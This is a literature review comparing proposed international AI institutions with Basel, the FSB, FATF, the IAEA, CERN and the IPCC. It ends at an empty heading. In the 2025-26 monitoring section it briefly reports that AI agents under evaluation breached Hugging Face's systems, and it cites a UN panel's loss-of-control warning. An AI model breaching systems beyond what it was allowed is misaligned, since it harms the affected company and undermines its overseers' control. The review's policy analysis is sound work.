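# Literature Reviews of International AI Institutions and What They Say of Basel, the FSB and FATF

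## The institutions being compared and the terms the reviews use

International institutions are standing bodies through which states, or officials acting for states, agree on rules and sometimes check on one another. Such bodies exist for nuclear material, climate science, bank capital and money laundering. People who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have often looked to them as models.

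Proposals to model AI institutions on existing ones go back at least to 2018, when Canada and France proposed a panel on AI patterned on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Most of the well-known proposals came in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's leaders wanted a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect and audit the most capable systems. LAION, a group that builds open datasets and models, asked for a public supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 accelerator chips, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a scientific body like the IPCC and a "Geotechnology Stability Board", a name close to that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). By the end of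 that year, *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) had listed forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies. But a phrase like "an IAEA for AI" is ambiguous, because the IAEA has both inspectors and a nuclear fuel bank, and someone who wants the first may have no interest in the second. The surveys therefore try to work out what exactly people might copy.

Three reviews are relevant here. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), published in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether AI needs one central international organisation or whether many would suffice, and weighed six considerations from the history of other fields. In a review published by the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Villalobos sorted proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. In *Global Governance* (2024),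 Microsoft published case studies by outside experts and asked what lessons existing institutions offer for governing AI internationally.

### The six bodies

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank regulation, chiefly for the capital that banks hold against losses. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich economies set it up at the end of 1974 after the West German bank Herstatt failed, according to the committee's own history. The committee now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors, according to its *Organisation and governance* page. Its decisions have no legal force under its *Charter*, which is not a treaty.

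The FSB looks for weak points in the financial system as a whole and coordinates the bodies that write standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. The leaders of the G20 established it in April 2009, during the global financial crisis, to replace a smaller forum from 1999, and it has been an association under Swiss law since January 2013. According to its latest financial statements (FSB, 2026), its 70 member institutions are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, together with 10 international organisations and standard-setters. The statements also show that the FSB has no assets or employees of its own. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, holds most of the staff contracts and covered 14.9 million of the FSB's 15.2 million Swiss francs in costs in the year to March 2026.

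The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the global standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The G7 countries founded it at their 1989 summit in Paris. It has 40 members, according to the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force* page. The FATF lists 38 of them as member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. The other two are the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The FATF's first mandate ran only to 1990. Ministers kept extending it, then made it open-ended in April 2019 (FATF, 2019) without giving the body a treaty.

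The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in 1957. Its members are states, and most of the world's states belong to it.

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs a shared particle physics laboratory near Geneva and has no regulatory role. Twelve European governments founded it through a convention that came into force in 1954, and its members are still states.

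The IPCC reviews published research on climate change and reports to governments on what scientists know and how sure they are. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created it in 1988, so it has no founding treaty. Its members are governments, and it does not tell them which policies to adopt.

Two of these details differ from Christina Parajon Skinner's chapter on the financial bodies in the Microsoft volume, which ties the creation of the FSB to a G20 meeting in Cannes. The BIS announced the new body on 3 April 2009, in *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board*, more than two years before the Cannes summit of November 2011. According to the FSB's own history, the leaders at Cannes called for a stronger and more lasting organisation, and the Swiss association was set up as a result.

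Skinner also writes that the BIS has no formal legal status, but an intergovernmental convention founded it in 1930. The description would suit the Basel Committee, which has no legal personality according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press. The two are easy to confuse because the BIS houses the Committee and provides its secretariat. The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because financial regulators cooperate through informal bodies that a treaty-based bank houses, staffs and, in the FSB's case, almost entirely funds. A reader who thought the BIS was also informal might conclude that they cooperate without any treaty. A new network for AI regulators would have to find a similar host or do without one.

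### Soft law and treaty law

A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that join it. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for example, commits its members to common traffic rules and to honouring one another's driving licences. A treaty-based organisation is an international body that states create by treaty, such as the IAEA or CERN.

Soft law consists of standards and commitments that states or regulators agree to follow without being legally bound to. One example is the Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of standards on the production, labelling and safety of food. Maas and Villalobos describe these standards as non-enforceable but internationally recognised.

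In the Basel Committee, the FSB and the FATF, national financial officials agree on non-binding standards and then review how well the others have applied them. Such bodies can be called "financial soft-law networks". The legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020* (2015) classes the FATF's acts as mere recommendations and notes that the mandate uses the word "members" and never "parties", the usual term for states that have joined a treaty. The FSB is registered in Switzerland, which gives it a legal existence under Swiss law, but its decisions still bind no member.

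"Non-binding" describes only the commitments between countries. The Basel Committee expects its members to write its standards into domestic law by a set date. Once a national authority has done so, banks in that country are legally required to follow them and can be penalized if they don't. Countries outside the Committee have adopted its standards too. In 1988 the Committee called for banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, and by its own account, virtually every country with internationally active banks introduced the rule.

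Of the three usual models from outside finance, only the IAEA, which checks what states do on their own territory, offers an example of binding international oversight. The IPCC has no treaty of its own and sets no standards. CERN has a treaty, but it sets up and funds a laboratory. The six bodies therefore do not divide neatly into three soft financial ones and three hard scientific or nuclear ones.

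### Centralisation, fragmentation and regime complexes

The number of bodies that deal with an issue is separate from whether their rules are binding. Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as placing the governance of an issue under the authority of a single umbrella body. Their example is trade, which is highly though not entirely centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO). A country's import tariffs usually have to stay within limits it accepted there.

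The three authors use "fragmentation" to mean a patchwork of international organisations that work on one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. In environmental protection, the standard example, separate treaties cover the ozone layer, climate change and the trade in endangered species, each with its own members and meetings. Fragmentation and centralisation are the ends of a scale, since some fragmentation will persist as long as there is no world government. The authors concede that their terms also carry a judgement, because "decentralisation" can sound like a virtue and "fragmentation" like a defect even when both describe the same set of institutions.

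In international relations, a regime is the set of principles, rules and procedures that states expect of one another in some area. Cihon and colleagues use the term "regime complex" for three or more regimes that share a common issue, have overlapping members and can interfere with one another. The internet is governed this way, with the technical standards behind an email coming from one venue, the rules on cybercrime from another and those on human rights from a third. Microsoft uses the term more loosely, for webs of formal and informal organisations that both coordinate and compete, and treats such webs as the normal condition of global governance in this century. The first definition includes the potential for trouble, whereas a reader of the Microsoft volume could take the term as a neutral description.

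The two distinctions are independent, so a field can combine them in any way. Environmental governance is fragmented and relies largely on treaties. Banking standards are soft law, but one committee writes nearly all the important ones. Finance as a whole falls between centralized and fragmented, with separate standard-setters for banks, insurers and securities markets and an FSB whose job includes finding the gaps and overlaps between them. The Basel Committee is a member of the FSB, while the FATF does not appear on the FSB's list of members. A proposal to govern AI "the way finance is governed" therefore leaves open whether AI should have one central body or several, and arguing for soft law does not mean arguing for fragmentation.

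### Listing a precedent and testing it

A review of proposals reports what people have suggested. It can show that many writers have invoked the IAEA and relatively few the FSB, and it can collect critics' objections. It does not show that the IAEA works better than the FSB, or that either works. Writers tend to cite institutions they have heard of, so the number of mentions may reflect how well known an institution is as much as how good it is. Maas and Villalobos write that they outlined the models without always assessing their weaknesses or effectiveness, and they put such an assessment first among their suggestions for further research.

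The Basel capital rules give an idea of what a test would involve. The 1988 standard spread widely, and in 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that the large international banks of the Group of Ten countries were meeting it. The rules succeeded as measured by compliance, but their purpose was a stable banking system. The Committee had issued a second version of the standard before the crisis of 2007–09, yet it writes that banks entered the crisis with too much leverage (borrowing relative to their own capital) and too little cash and easily sold assets.

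This evidence alone doesn't show that Basel failed. Without the rules, banks might have held even less capital, and the crisis might have come earlier or been deeper. Neither the spread of a standard nor a single crisis is enough to show whether the standard worked. A researcher would need a comparison, for instance between countries that adopted the standard early and similar ones that adopted it late, and a way to separate the effect of the rules from everything else that happened to banks in those years.

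Even a good answer for banking would still have to be shown to apply to AI. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a Google DeepMind post, Ho (2023) called analogies with civil aviation, CERN and the IAEA a useful start, but warned that the technologies emerging from AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. The same caution applies to finance. Bank supervisors could build on powers they already held at home, over firms that already needed a licence to operate. Whether AI regulators have similar powers depends on each country's AI law, so studying Basel cannot settle it.

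The surveys differ in how close they come to testing their claims. The Microsoft case studies were written by people who have studied the institutions or worked in them. These writers know in detail how a body runs, though insiders are not always the best judges of whether it succeeds. Cihon and colleagues go further than listing proposals and use episodes from trade, environmental and arms control negotiations to argue for and against centralisation. However, they chose those episodes to illustrate particular considerations, not by systematic sampling. One such episode can establish that a danger is real, but it would take more cases to show how often the danger occurs and whether it would affect a body for AI.

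## Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020): should AI governance be centralised?

At the start of 2020, AI had no international body of its own. The United States had blocked a panel proposed by Canada and France at the G7 the year before, and negotiators had moved the idea to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Several UN agencies and standards bodies were each working on some part of the subject. Cihon and colleagues used the history of environmental, trade and security agreements to examine whether this fragmentation was a problem.

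Cihon, Maas and Kemp wanted to know what tends to happen when states govern an issue through a single central body, whatever its form. They did not propose a particular one. Such a body could cover only high-risk uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare, or it could govern the computing hardware that AI depends on.

### The six considerations

Political power is an argument for centralisation. The paper's main example is the WTO, whose rule that members treat one another equally became the basis of world trade. The WTO also influences other fields. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with its rules, which the literature calls a chilling effect. Environmental governance has no such central body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against one another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged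 industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not address this until the Kigali Amendment of 2016 (the paper dates it to 2015).

The chilling effect shows that a central body can be strong, but it is less clearly an advantage of centralisation, because an environmentalist would see it as a harm. A powerful AI organisation might likewise discourage useful work elsewhere.

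Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation. There are hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings, reporting duties and secretariat, and poorer countries struggle to keep up with this "treaty congestion". Cihon, Maas and Kemp saw the same problem starting in AI, where campaign groups could not afford to attend simultaneous meetings around the world and every organisation had to hire its own scarce machine learning experts. Companies are more likely to get the rules they want if their critics cannot afford to attend.

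Cihon, Maas and Kemp count slowness and brittleness against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO. In the Uruguay round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Such talks tend to take longer when a few states have much more at stake than the rest and when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI.

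The tariff comparison is weaker than it looks because the Uruguay round also covered services, agriculture and intellectual property, and created the WTO. Those 91 months therefore produced the same institution that Cihon, Maas and Kemp cite as their best example of political power.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp use "brittleness" to mean the risk that a central body falls under the influence of those it regulates, or fails to adapt when its problem changes. They cite accusations of undue corporate influence over the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's difficulty reforming itself in the 1990s. But powerful actors can also dominate a fragmented system, because they can send people to every forum. Cihon and colleagues conclude that brittleness depends far more on design than on centralisation, and suggest remedies such as periodic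 renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a mandate lapses unless members renew it.

The other consideration against centralisation is the trade-off between breadth and depth. Strict rules put states off joining, so rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement expected the US Senate to refuse a treaty with binding targets. They settled for a system of pledges and reviews that a president could join alone, but the United States still left. The authors think a central body for AI will probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. They see a possible way out in "critical mass" agreements, in which the states that matter most sign up to separate measures, such as testing standards for autonomous weapons.

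Forum shopping, where states or companies pick the venue that suits them, can help or harm. Developed countries resisted UN trade officials' attempts to deal with intellectual property and pushed the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to what became the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind. But campaigners against landmines also changed venue when talks in the UN's conventional weapons forum stalled, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning the mines. A well-designed central body could deter forum shopping, including beneficial moves like the landmine campaign's.

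Policy coordination can also favour either centralisation or decentralisation. A central body reduces conflicting mandates and gives states an obvious place to meet. But separate bodies can adjust to one another without a central authority, as when organisations in other fields cut greenhouse gas emissions at the request of the UN climate conference. Many trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades.

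Four of the six considerations draw on evidence from the GATT and the WTO, so the six are not independent. If trade is a poor guide to AI, the evidence for several of them is weaker.

### A fate worse than fragmentation

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective organisation can block better ones by occupying the field, and if a prominent one fails publicly, it could discredit later attempts. A fragmented system can fail completely only if all its parts fail together.

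Cihon, Maas and Kemp also conceded that the structure of governance might not be the real problem. States with a technological lead have opposed limits on autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare, and a new organisation would not change their interests. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are centralised and powerful, but both had American support from the start and may simply have given American power an institutional form.

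Since fragmentation was likely to persist for a while, the authors recommended watching it, and proposed three things to monitor:

- **Conflict:** how far the principles and rules of different bodies contradict one another.
- **Coordination:** whether the bodies take steps to work together, for example through liaison arrangements and joint projects.
- **Catalyst:** whether the system organises itself to fill gaps that no body covers.

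Researchers would survey experts and practitioners, map which bodies cite which, and use language-processing software to look for contradictions between documents. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's board of agency heads could regularly review the results to inform a decision on whether to centralise. However, the scheme does not specify how much conflict, or how many unfilled gaps, would justify a central body.

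### What the paper loses by leaving out finance

The conference version does not discuss the Basel Committee, the FSB or FATF. Its only financial examples are the IMF and the World Bank. The journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), draws on environment, trade and security, according to its abstract. It keeps the six considerations and both recommendations, and adds an application to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

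The omission matters most for the two considerations that count against centralisation. The slow central regimes in the conference paper rest on treaties, while informal groups with few members appear as a strength of decentralised governance. The Basel Committee is informal but also the central rule-maker for bank capital. Without a case like this, one cannot tell how much of the delay comes from centralising an issue and how much from negotiating and ratifying a treaty. Basel would not necessarily make central bodies look fast, since its capital standard came more than thirteen years after the Committee was founded, but none of that time was spent ratifying a treaty.

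Basel also complicates the choice between breadth and depth. Its capital standard spread from a few rich countries to most of the world. This looks like the critical-mass approach that Cihon, Maas and Kemp hoped for, and it has a longer record than their own examples. The drawback was that countries outside the Committee took on rules they had no vote on.

The other two networks are relevant to how an AI institution should be designed. Until 2019 the FATF had fixed-term mandates, which were close to the sunset clause that Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommend. The FSB is an example of a middle course between a single central body like the WTO and many separate bodies left to organise themselves.

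Opponents of centralisation could also have drawn on finance. When one committee writes the standard for nearly everyone, a flaw in it can reach nearly every banking system at once, and the crisis of 2007–09 would have been an obvious place to examine that danger. Omitting finance therefore does not show that the paper is wrong about AI, though it does mean that the paper's evidence against centralisation is partly evidence against treaties.

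### Regime complexes and the case against new bodies

By 2024 there were many more proposals, but less faith in a single organisation. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued that a regime complex would end up governing AI. They expected it to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security. Different groups of countries could make progress on each of these without waiting for a treaty. Klein and Patrick listed drawbacks similar to those in the 2020 paper: gaps, duplication and forum shopping, which is especially likely among rivals such as the United States and China.

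They also complained that people who proposed models from other fields had seldom examined whether the models fit. They did examine this for the IPCC. Its assessments have authority because thousands of scientists contribute and governments approve the text, but this also means they appear only every six or seven years. A report on AI produced this way would be out of date by the time it was published. Klein and Patrick suggested several smaller panels instead, like the three that serve the Montreal Protocol.

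Cihon, Maas and Kemp discuss the financial bodies less in these passages. They recommend that an AI panel scan for emerging dangers as the FSB does for the financial system, but they don't discuss how well the FSB does it. They also list Basel's capital standards with standard time and internet addresses as classic technical standards. The comparison is misleading because no country gains by leaving a shared system of time zones. Capital rules cost banks money, so a country can attract business by relaxing them. Many AI safety rules would have the same problem.

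Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, a policy paper in *International Affairs*, compared founding new central institutions with strengthening the weak regime complex that already existed. They judged each option by whether it would help states coordinate and whether its decision-making would be democratic, and they preferred strengthening what existed. Governments distrust one another because they treat AI as a source of economic and military advantage. Existing organisations already suffer from inertia and overlapping mandates, and new bodies could add to the overlap.

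They were sceptical of the usual models. The IAEA gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, helped by broad agreement on the danger of nuclear weapons, and the IPCC built on decades of scientific cooperation. AI had neither such agreement nor such a history of cooperation. They pointed instead to climate policy after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, when governments moved from seeking a central agreement to acting at many levels. For AI, they proposed that the OECD supply expert guidance for the time being, ideally with a mandate from the G20, as it had done on international tax.

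Two steps in Roberts and colleagues' argument are questionable. They cite the 2020 journal article for the claim that central mandates are often brittle, but the conference version attributes brittleness mostly to design. They also reject an IAEA for AI partly because AI lacks nuclear technology's physical bottlenecks. Yet they describe US export controls on semiconductors, and the 2020 paper noted that computing power is highly concentrated. AI therefore differs from nuclear technology only in degree on this point, though chips may be harder to control than uranium.

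The existing bodies also had a poor record. All 193 UNESCO member states supported its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice, according to a count cited by Roberts and colleagues. Strengthening such institutions requires cooperation from many of the same governments that would be needed to found new ones.

Maas has since returned to the subject in a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Oxford University Press). He argues that institutions must cope with changes in how people use AI, AI's effects on international law, and political shifts among the bodies that govern AI. An arrangement that suits today's systems may be too static for later ones. This extends the earlier worry about brittleness, because the tools of governance may change along with the technology.

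### The monitoring questions in 2025 and 2026

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, according to a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*).

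China had meanwhile proposed a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By 9 November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The organisation was still being set up then.

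On **conflict**, the stated principles hardly differ. WAICO's agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, which few people at the Dialogue would dispute. Membership is more likely to cause conflict. Xinhua's report on the signing names China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) adds eight later signatories, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. None of these fourteen countries belongs to the G7. If WAICO begins to write standards, companies and governments may face one set from WAICO and another from bodies where Western states have more influence. Comparing official texts, one of the methods suggested in 2020, could miss this risk until the standards appeared.

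**Coordination** is easiest to see inside the UN. The panel presented its report at the Dialogue, so the scientists had a regular audience of governments. The signs of coordination between the UN and WAICO are friendly but less concrete. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and in a speech the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Cihon and colleagues proposed to measure liaison arrangements and joint projects, and the speech is neither of these.

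The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the best evidence of a **catalyst**. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the panel's 40 experts completed their first report in three months, which partly answers the worry that an IPCC for AI would be too slow. In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. Cihon and colleagues listed high-level machine intelligence in 2020 among the problems that international law did not clearly cover, and the UN now has a body that studies a closely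 related danger within months of an incident.

Neither the panel, which assesses evidence, nor the Dialogue, which provides a place to talk, can inspect a company or impose a rule. WAICO will have a treaty, but Cao and Sun report that China wants it to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. That could ease the participation problem without creating any oversight of the most capable systems.

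Some lawyers want WAICO to do more. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang argued that it should be able to set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. Huang drew on the IAEA, civil aviation, telecommunications and CERN, but not on any of the financial networks. Huang proposed a framework convention, with protocols added as states agree on them, to avoid the long negotiations that a full treaty would need.

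## Maas and Villalobos (2023): seven models for an international AI institution

Maas had earlier written with Cihon and Kemp about how many bodies should govern AI. *International AI Institutions*, written three years later with José Jaime Villalobos, sorts proposals for a new body into seven models by what the body would do. It matches these models with 35 institutions that people commonly cite as examples, 24 more that Maas and Villalobos found promising but rarely discussed, and 49 proposals for new AI bodies.

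The catalogue leaves out a good deal by design. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches to governing AI internationally:

- regulate AI at home and let the effects spread abroad
- apply international law as it stands
- adapt existing organisations
- found new institutions on the pattern of old ones
- invent institutions that have no precedent

Maas and Villalobos cover only new institutions, and mostly those with a precedent. They mention in passing a proposal for a G20 coordinating committee for AI. This is close to how the FSB began, since it also came out of the G20. But the catalogue excludes the proposal because it would adapt an existing forum.

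They also warn that people who call for new institutions may underestimate how much has changed since governments founded the old ones. States now tend to extend existing norms and bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. If that continues, a new AI body is more likely to resemble the Basel Committee than the IAEA, though Maas and Villalobos don't draw this conclusion.

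### The seven models

| Model | Function | Main example | Recorded critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Give governments a shared knowledge base | IPCC | AI lacks the decades of joint assessment that preceded the IPCC, and researchers often cannot get the data |
| Political consensus and norms | Help states agree on a response | OECD, G7, G20 | Wide membership produces weak agreements, which may bind nobody |
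| Policy coordination | Align national rules | WTO, civil aviation and shipping agencies, FATF | Standards may lag behind the technology, and states may not join |
| Enforcement | Stop dangerous production, spread or use | IAEA | Nuclear safeguards fit AI poorly, and states would resist such close oversight |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Find weak points, warn and coordinate in a crisis | FSB | A response may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
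| Joint research | Pool money and talent | CERN | It could draw safety researchers away from AI companies, and models could leak |
| Distribution of benefits | Give poorer countries access | Gavi (vaccines), IAEA fuel bank | It could spread dangerous technology, and poorer countries may have little real say |

The IAEA appears under three of the models: coordination, enforcement and, because of its fuel bank, the distribution of benefits. Maas and Villalobos also suggest that the IAEA's 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents could be a pattern for warnings about AI emergencies. The IPCC, CERN, FATF and the FSB appear under one model each. The UN has since set up counterparts to two of the models, a scientific panel on AI and, for political consensus-building, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

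The Basel Committee is missing from both the main text and the summary table that accompanied the review's announcement. It would have been hard to place under a single model, because it writes soft-law standards, like the food standards commission listed under norm-setting, but also aligns national regulation, like FATF.

### What sorting by function hides

FATF and the FSB are both soft-law networks whose members review one another, but the catalogue lists them under different models, alongside institutions of other kinds. FATF is listed with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which are UN agencies with treaties. The FSB is listed with the UN's disaster risk office and Interpol's system of "red notices". A reader asking whether a soft-law network of regulators would suit AI would have to find both entries, notice what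 they have in common and add Basel from elsewhere.

Maas and Villalobos ask, in general terms, whether states need to establish a new organisation formally or whether an informal club would do at first, and they leave the answer to later research. They note that an informal arrangement can become more formal over time, as the GATT did when it became the WTO. But the Basel Committee has stayed informal for more than fifty years, so this change is not inevitable.

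Maas and Villalobos also propose combining models and give four examples, such as a regulator that coordinates rules and verifies compliance. None of the four combines industry rule-making with crisis management. Finance has combined the two since 2009, because the Basel Committee is a member of the FSB.

### The International AI Organization

The proposal most similar to FATF is the International AI Organization (IAIO). Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed it in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) to cover AI outside military and intelligence use. Villalobos was one of the paper's twelve authors. Maas and Villalobos list the proposal's advantages but no objections specific to it.

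The IAIO would certify jurisdictions and leave companies to national regulators. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum international standards in law and show that it can enforce them. The proposal sketches a national regulator that would license the training and release of models above a threshold of, for example, 10²⁴ computing operations. It would also license the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips.

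Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those places. In a stricter version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. This is meant to stop states from leaving enforcement to one another, which they tend to do because punishing a country that breaks an agreement is costly. If the punishment is already in every participant's law, it happens by default, and states that want to avoid it have to organise. Trager and colleagues concede that the stricter version would be harder to launch. If a large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could shrink back to the looser version or collapse.

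The authors preferred national regulators to international inspectors because states with leading AI companies would fear for their trade secrets. Countries too small or poor to build a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms.

They name ICAO, the IMO and FATF as precedents, and GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, names the same three. ICAO and the IMO are precedents for the link to market access. ICAO audits national aviation regulators, for instance, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. FATF is a precedent for the method of assessment. It examines both whether a country has the right laws and whether its authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes in fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. The authors treat FATF's "black" and "grey" lists of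 countries with weak controls as its version of certification.

That comparison is loose, because an unassessed country does not appear on FATF's lists, whereas under the IAIO it would have no certificate and would be shut out. The IAIO would therefore be harsher on countries that are slow to build a regulator, even if they have done nothing wrong.

Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. They argue that a body can operate without a treaty, citing ICANN, which manages internet domain names, the International Organization for Standardization, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections. FATF would have been a better example, because it already assesses governments' regulation without a treaty.

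Maas and Villalobos give weak evidence that FATF works. They report that 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but concede in a footnote that trends in money laundering, and hence FATF's effectiveness, are hard to assess. The figure also measures compliance with the recommendations, whereas they wanted to borrow FATF's assessment of outcomes. They do give an outcome for aviation, where accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite a many-thousandfold rise in passengers. Better aircraft must account for part of that fall, so the numbers don't isolate ICAO's contribution.

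There is also a practical difficulty, because a customs officer can't see which AI model helped to design a product or where the model was trained, whereas airport staff know where a plane has come from. The authors acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export control systems will have to keep evolving to deal with it.

### The Geotechnology Stability Board

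Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI power paradox* (2023) called for at least three new regimes. The first was a scientific body like the IPCC. The second would manage the rivalry between the United States and China, perhaps by applying arms-control methods to chips and data centres. The third was a Geotechnology Stability Board, for which they named the FSB as a model. They called their approach "technoprudentialism", after the "macroprudential" work of the FSB, the BIS and the IMF, which look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. They mentioned neither the Basel Committee nor FATF.

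The Board would pool expertise, look for weaknesses and help governments prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading. It would deal directly with the largest AI companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compare to systemically important banks, whose failure would endanger the rest of the financial system. It would also prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules are laxest. If someone published an extremely dangerous open model, the Board would need the authority to remove it or to direct national authorities to do so.

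The FSB has no equivalent of that last power. Its decisions do not bind its members, so it cannot order a national regulator to act. It is a precedent for a board that assesses risks and coordinates responses, but a board that takes software off the internet would need a different precedent and probably a treaty.

Rival powers also need a reason to take part. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Bremmer's consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that financial regulators can work largely outside geopolitics because everyone recognises stability as a vital public good. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* similarly argues that the United States, China and Europe cooperate in the BIS, the IMF and the FSB despite their other conflicts because all of them would suffer badly if global finance broke down.

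This account is reasonable for finance, but it is hard to reconcile with what Bremmer and Suleyman say about AI. They write that the US and Chinese governments both see AI development as zero-sum, and that each worries more about the other's lead than about the technology's dangers. If so, AI lacks the shared interest that is supposed to explain cooperation in the FSB. A serious accident might create one, since the G20 founded the FSB during a financial crisis. Even in finance the shared interest has limits, as FATF's suspension of Russia shows.

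The FSB's membership also fits poorly with Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal. They want AI governance to be watertight everywhere, because a single badly governed country could let a dangerous system out, but the FSB has members from only 25 jurisdictions. A board of that size could include the countries with the leading AI companies but would not meet Bremmer and Suleyman's standard.

### Why the financial models have so few critics

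Most of the objections that Maas and Villalobos collected concern the IAEA. Some critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Others doubt that states would agree to such intrusive oversight, or fear that central control over advanced AI would entrench the companies that already lead. Several point to the IAEA's slow growth. It began work in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation after the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997.

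Maas and Villalobos also detail criticisms of the IPCC as a model for AI. Climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, whereas researchers who study digital technologies often depend on companies for access. Without decisive evidence about where AI is heading, they add, a scientific panel might provoke disagreement among researchers instead of settling it.

Maas and Villalobos found almost no objections to an institution modeled on the FSB, which they attribute to how few such proposals there have been. They suggest one possible objection themselves, that countermeasures might be too difficult or too slow once a misaligned system is in use. Under policy coordination, they record concerns that conventions are hard to monitor and that standards fall behind, but none specifically about FATF. Trager and colleagues refer readers to a debate over FATF's effectiveness, which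 Maas and Villalobos don't discuss.

So the short list of objections to the financial models is a sign that few people have looked for any, and it is no reason to prefer those models. Some objections to the IAEA also don't count against bodies like FATF. One critic in the review argued against copying the IAEA's safeguards and recommended its advisory missions instead, in which outsiders assess how well prepared a country's regulation is, which is fairly close to what FATF does.

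### Other surveys of the same ground

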